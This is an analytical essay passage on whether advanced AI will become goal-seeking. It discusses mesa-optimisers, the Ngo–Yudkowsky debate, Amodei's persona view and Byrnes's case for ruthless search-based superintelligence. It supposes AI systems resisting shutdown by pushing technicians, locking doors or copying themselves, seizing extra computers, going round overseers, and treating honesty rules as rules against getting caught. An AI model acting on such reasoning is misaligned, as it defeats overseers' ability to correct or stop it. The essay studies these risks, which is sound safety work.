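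- If it could keep running only by copying its software to another computer, which it has never done, then pseudoconsequentialism gives us no reason to expect it to try. A robot that could forecast, and that knew enough about computers, might do it on the first day.

We could also cancel all the remaining deliveries and tell the robot. If it had been resisting shutdown in order to deliver parcels, it should stop resisting. A robot with a trained tendency to guard its switch would keep guarding it, as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it dislikes.

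The two robots also need different remedies. Penalising the robot for pushing technicians will probably weaken a shaped tendency to push them, but a robot that forecasts may lock the door instead. Arbital warns that when we block one way of reaching an outcome, the next best way is often a very similar one that we forgot to block.

The contrast is less clear if training is varied. A system trained on thousands of tasks in which gathering resources helped may acquire a general tendency to gather them, even in new tasks. This tendency would look like an instrumental strategy and could do as much damage. If the system kept gathering resources when they were plainly no use, that would be a sign that it was not following such a strategy.

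### Does harm require an internal search?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, attribute the danger to systems that search. They define an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. They coined the term *mesa-optimiser* for a network that becomes an optimiser through training. Taufeeque and colleagues apply the term to the Sokoban network.

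This definition is stricter than the internal requirement, under which a system needs a forecast but not a stored objective. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called the definition very mechanistic and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as one of the alternatives. The paper allows that an observer can infer some objective even for a brick, but that objective may be as empty as the ones in Shah's construction.

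Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might produce a search. Suppose a system must deal with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the system for each situation, or on building a search that supplies x bits whenever the system runs. If building the search costs f(x), each situation receives:

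(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search uses up 50 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, putting all of P into tuning gives each kind 100 bits, while putting half into search gives each kind 50 bits of tuning and 10 of search, or 60 in total. With 200 kinds, tuning alone gives each kind 5 bits, while the even split gives 2.5 + 10 = 12.5. The split does better with 200 kinds because the tuning has to be divided among them, while the system can use its whole search in every situation.

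They call this a toy model. It assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, so nothing learned in one can help in another, and this heavily favours search. Real situations overlap, and a driver who has learned one roundabout can manage most others. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect more search as tasks become more varied, but we can't use it to work out how varied they have to be.

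The practical worry is that the network's objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might go to the doors or, just as skilfully, to the red objects.

Matthew Barnett argued in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020) that a learned system can competently do the wrong thing in new conditions without any search. He imagines a program that learns to land a spacecraft in a simulator where the landing pad is always red. It might learn a set of rules for firing the thrusters, based on where the red ground is, and a switch that selects the rule for each situation. If the ground is red somewhere else, the program will land smoothly in the wrong place. A comment on the post adds the example of ants that follow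 one another in a circle, a "death spiral" that is hard to predict from their ordinary behaviour and requires no search inside any ant.

Barnett is right that a system can keep its skills in a new situation but lose its intended goal, even if it doesn't search. Search still affects how far the system will get, though. If a cliff stands between the spacecraft and the red ground, and the simulator never had cliffs, the program with a list of rules may well fly into it, while a program that tries out routes internally could go round. A system that searches is therefore harder to stop from reaching the wrong goal.

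Hubinger's definition may also exclude too much. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* points out that people might not qualify, since presumably no part of the brain stores an explicit function for us to maximise. The Sokoban network is also hard to classify, because researchers could read its routes but found no stored measure of their length. A comment on the post suggests defining the problem by the intentional stance, whether or not the system searches. That would cover people, the lander and the Sokoban network, but researchers could no longer hope to find the stored objective and read it, as they could under the narrower definition.

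### Red cars and blue cars

If a system could become very capable without searching much for ways to change the world, developers could use it with less risk. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised this possibility with Yudkowsky in an online conversation in September 2021. They agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI would be very hard, but disagreed about how soon the difficulty starts.

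Ngo suggested that systems trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. Such systems might understand the world better than we do but be much less inclined to act on it. He gave the hypothetical example of an AI that trains only on proving theorems and becomes far better at it than any person, without having goals about anything outside mathematics. He took GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence for his view, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very "agentic".

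Yudkowsky replied that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but cannot drive blue ones at all, because the two problems have too much in common. He thought that proving hard theorems and manipulating people also have more in common than they seem to. People prove theorems by reusing abilities that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other people, so an AI that could prove theorems deeply enough might be close to having those other abilities as well. He described GPT-3 as an interaction between huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that adding more layers alone would not make it a true general intelligence.

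Ngo's best argument was that people's history makes their desire for power unsurprising, and that an AI that had only answered questions would have a different history. People had to survive by running around and competing all day, and power resembles things they evolved to want, such as control of a tribe. He also argued that evolution did very little to optimise brains for science, which suggests that scientific ability at Einstein's level may be easier to build than an equal talent for taking over the world. Yudkowsky accepted much of this, including that people's history made them more agentic, but said that Ngo would keep overestimating how separable the two abilities are until he knew what they have in common.

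Yudkowsky also conceded that a shallow mind might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, by memorising a great many patterns and searching very deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. His claim was only about problems that need deep understanding, and he admitted that he had had little luck explaining what makes understanding deep. Without that explanation, nobody can say in advance which problems need it.

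The planning found inside Sokoban networks and small language models is very specialised, which gives Ngo some support. But those systems are far less capable than the ones that worried Yudkowsky. Developers also train language models to complete long tasks as well as to predict text, which departs from the training Ngo had in mind and makes the models' history more like the one he thought made people agentic.

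### Traps for resources

One proposal ignores how a system chooses and defines consequentialists by what they accumulate. Some things give influence over many others. Control of a factory, for example, helps with far more projects than an unusual style of dancing does. On this proposal, a consequentialist is a *pattern trap*, a set of reflexes that work together to take in such resources, with somewhere to keep them. A rock isn't one, because it does nothing with a banknote left on it, and anyone can take the note back. A squirrel that kept picking up nuts and dropping them wouldn't be much of one either.

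If the proposal is right, habits of working should carry over to new situations. Staff of a licensing office who follow the rulebook to the letter will probably also obey an incompetent new director, while staff who are used to getting things done by bending rules, calling in favours and going round obstacles will probably go round the director too. Developers who train an AI to get results by whatever route is open should therefore not expect it to make an exception for its overseers.

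This is a fair warning, but resources and cleverness don't always go together. Incompetent office staff can still unite against a director. Leading politicians gain a great deal of influence but don't seem especially good at forecasting or at a wide range of unrelated tasks. Having large effects isn't enough to make something a consequentialist either. The virus that causes covid has infected billions of people and evolved to evade vaccines, but no virus particle predicts anything.

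The virus did find new means without a forecast, but it took a huge number of attempts. Suppose that one copy in ten million has a mutation that gets past a new vaccine. Among ten billion copies, about a thousand will have it, and their descendants can take over. Nearly all the other copies gain nothing. A process that can continue despite so many failures doesn't need to predict which attempt will work. The warehouse robot can't learn to escape this way if the technicians will notice its first clumsy attempt.

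One could conclude that selection processes such as evolution and training are the real consequentialists, not the spiders or networks they select. Selection even has an advantage over a planner, because it responds to actual outcomes, while a planner responds only to predictions, which may be wrong.

But this reverses Yudkowsky's definition, because selection involves no predictions. It also directs attention to the wrong place once a system is in use. Hubinger and colleagues note that after training, a network's behaviour depends only on what is now inside it, and no longer on the objective its developers trained it on. If training ends in March and the network meets a new opportunity in June, any response has to come from the network. This changes if developers let the network keep learning while it is in use, because selection then continues.

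### Goals and ways of working

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei sets out the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. Developers train models to achieve many different goals in many environments, and gaining power helps with most of them. The models will therefore learn either an inherent tendency to seek power or a way of reasoning about each task that leads them to seek it. The first would be a shaped policy and the second would be consequentialist cognition, but in this argument both have the same result.

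Amodei, who runs Anthropic, objects that this assumes a model with a single narrow goal, pursued in "a clean, consequentialist manner". He says his company's researchers have found models to be much messier, with a wide range of humanlike motivations, or *personas*, picked up from human-written text. Later training seems mainly to select among these personas rather than give the model a new goal. It can also teach a model *how* to do its tasks, so that the model doesn't have to work that out from a goal.

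He doesn't conclude that AI is safe. A model might act out the rebellious machines it has read about, take a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or decide that it is in a video game where the aim is to defeat everyone else. It might even want power because it has a power-hungry personality, not because power would help with anything. So Amodei, like Barnett, thinks that great harm doesn't require a search for ways to reach a goal. He disagrees with the claim that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. (He also has a commercial interest in the question, and the research on personas that he cites is his own company's.)

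A comment on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to the essay, says that the picture of an AI with a single goal is the conclusion of an argument, not a hidden assumption. Even an AI with complicated values might end up pursuing one thing. Suppose it values both parks and statues, and using *a* units of material on parks is worth 1 − 1/a² to it, while using *b* units on statues is worth 1 − 1/b. Both values level off at 1, but the value of statues does so more slowly. With 1,000 units, the best plan uses about 12 per cent on parks. With a million units it uses about 1 per cent, and with a billion about 0.1 per cent. The more material the AI has, the more it looks as though it cares only about statues.

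The mathematics is sound, but it applies to a system that already uses every resource it can get to maximise a fixed function of the whole world. Amodei argues that models may not be like that.

His side is most convincing when it contrasts consequentialist reasoning with *shaped cognition*. Suppose one programming assistant looks for whatever action makes it most likely that the software gets written, and notices that seizing more computers would help. Training has shaped another assistant's thinking so that it does the kinds of things that produce good code. This second assistant may be able to follow the argument for seizing computers, find no mistake in it, and still just write the code. Similarly, a person can agree that she would be richer if she cheated her friends and feel no inclination to do it. Leela's "forgotten" puzzles are a small-scale example of a network that represents a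 line of play while another tendency decides its move.

People both reason about consequences and rely on experience. They could not have reached the Moon just by repeating what had worked before, but experienced fire officers mostly recognise a situation and act, and beginners who try to work out the consequences of every option often do worse. A system can also combine the two. A programming assistant has to predict what its code will do, and that prediction guides its choices. The safety question is whether it makes similar predictions about its own shutdown or its overseers, and whether it acts on them.

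An opponent can accept all of this about present systems and still argue that planning for outcomes is extremely effective, and that this shows in fierce competition with few limits rather than in ordinary life, where people get by without much planning. If one developer builds an AI that never considers certain effective actions, another can build a stronger one that does. This is a serious argument about where competition may lead, but it is weaker as a prediction about a particular system, since an assistant can be good enough to write all of a company's software without being the strongest agent that anyone could build.

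### Search or imitation

Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed case for the pessimists in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. His argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that could run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, would not do so by acting at random. Something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. In practice there are two explanations. Either the AI searches for actions that will bring about what it wants, or it imitates people.
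3. Search is ruthless by default, because it accepts any means that works.
4. Language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, which is why they aren't ruthless. But imitation will not take them far beyond what people have already done.
5. Superintelligence will therefore depend on search, whether it grows out of language models or replaces them, and it will be ruthless unless someone discovers how to prevent this.

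The third step is that a strong search turns an innocent-sounding rule against lying into a rule against getting caught. Suppose an AI rates its plans for honesty, and one plan in 1,000 is dishonest but gets a higher rating than any honest plan. If the AI finds such a plan, it will choose it because it has the best rating. The chance of finding one is about 1 per cent if the AI considers 10 plans and over 99 per cent if it considers 5,000, even though the flaw in the rating is the same in both cases.

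One reply is that a planner ranks outcomes by its own internal concepts, which could include loyalty, caution or keeping promises. That is possible, but the same search would then look for plans that merely score well on those concepts. The reply is stronger with a further point: any planner in the real world has to guard against errors in its own predictions, or it will keep choosing plans that it wrongly predicts will work. The methods that solve this problem might also help keep its values intact.

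Byrnes's second step counts both reinforcement learning in general and planning as sources of consequentialism, but the two behave differently in new situations. A program like the Pong player may be ruthless in that training strengthens any trick that wins points, including ones its makers would hate, but the program first has to try the trick by chance. A planner can use a trick the first time it becomes available, perhaps long after developers have finished testing the planner.

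The fourth step rests on a thought experiment that Byrnes describes in the discussion under his post. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then looking for new sciences of the kind that people have invented since 30,000 BC. He thinks that language models as we know them couldn't produce any. To do so, they would have to keep changing their own weights, and something would have to select which new ideas to keep, based on what works. Over the centuries, that selection would dilute whatever the models had absorbed from human writing, including the niceness.

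Several people in the *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* discussion disagree with this. One points out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of language model training, which casts doubt on the claim that nearly everything comes from imitation. The same commenter argues that a good enough imitation of people would include how they invent things as well as their social instincts. Byrnes answers that a model can imitate Joe before and after he spends a month studying a subject but not the process that changed him, at least not well enough to apply it to a subject nobody has studied yet.

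Another commenter thinks it more likely than not that developers can preserve a decent character by continuing to train for it while the model learns. Byrnes replies that this kind of training works because, in human writing, people who say they will be honest usually are. If everyone in every book who promised honesty went on to lie, training a model to describe itself as honest would produce a model that lies. He argues that the further a model moves from human writing, the less we can rely on that connection.

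Byrnes argues that someone who ruthlessly wanted only grandchildren should have more of them than someone with ordinary affections, because the ruthless person could copy whatever worked for the other. Yet evolution gave people love and curiosity as ends in themselves. He suggests that evolution had no way to build the ruthless drive into a brain, and that people aren't good enough at long-term planning for it to have produced more grandchildren. If the second explanation is right, feelings shaped by evolution serve a poor forecaster better than calculation does, and their advantage shrinks as forecasts improve. Good behaviour from an AI that forecasts badly would then be weak evidence of how a successor that forecasts well will behave.
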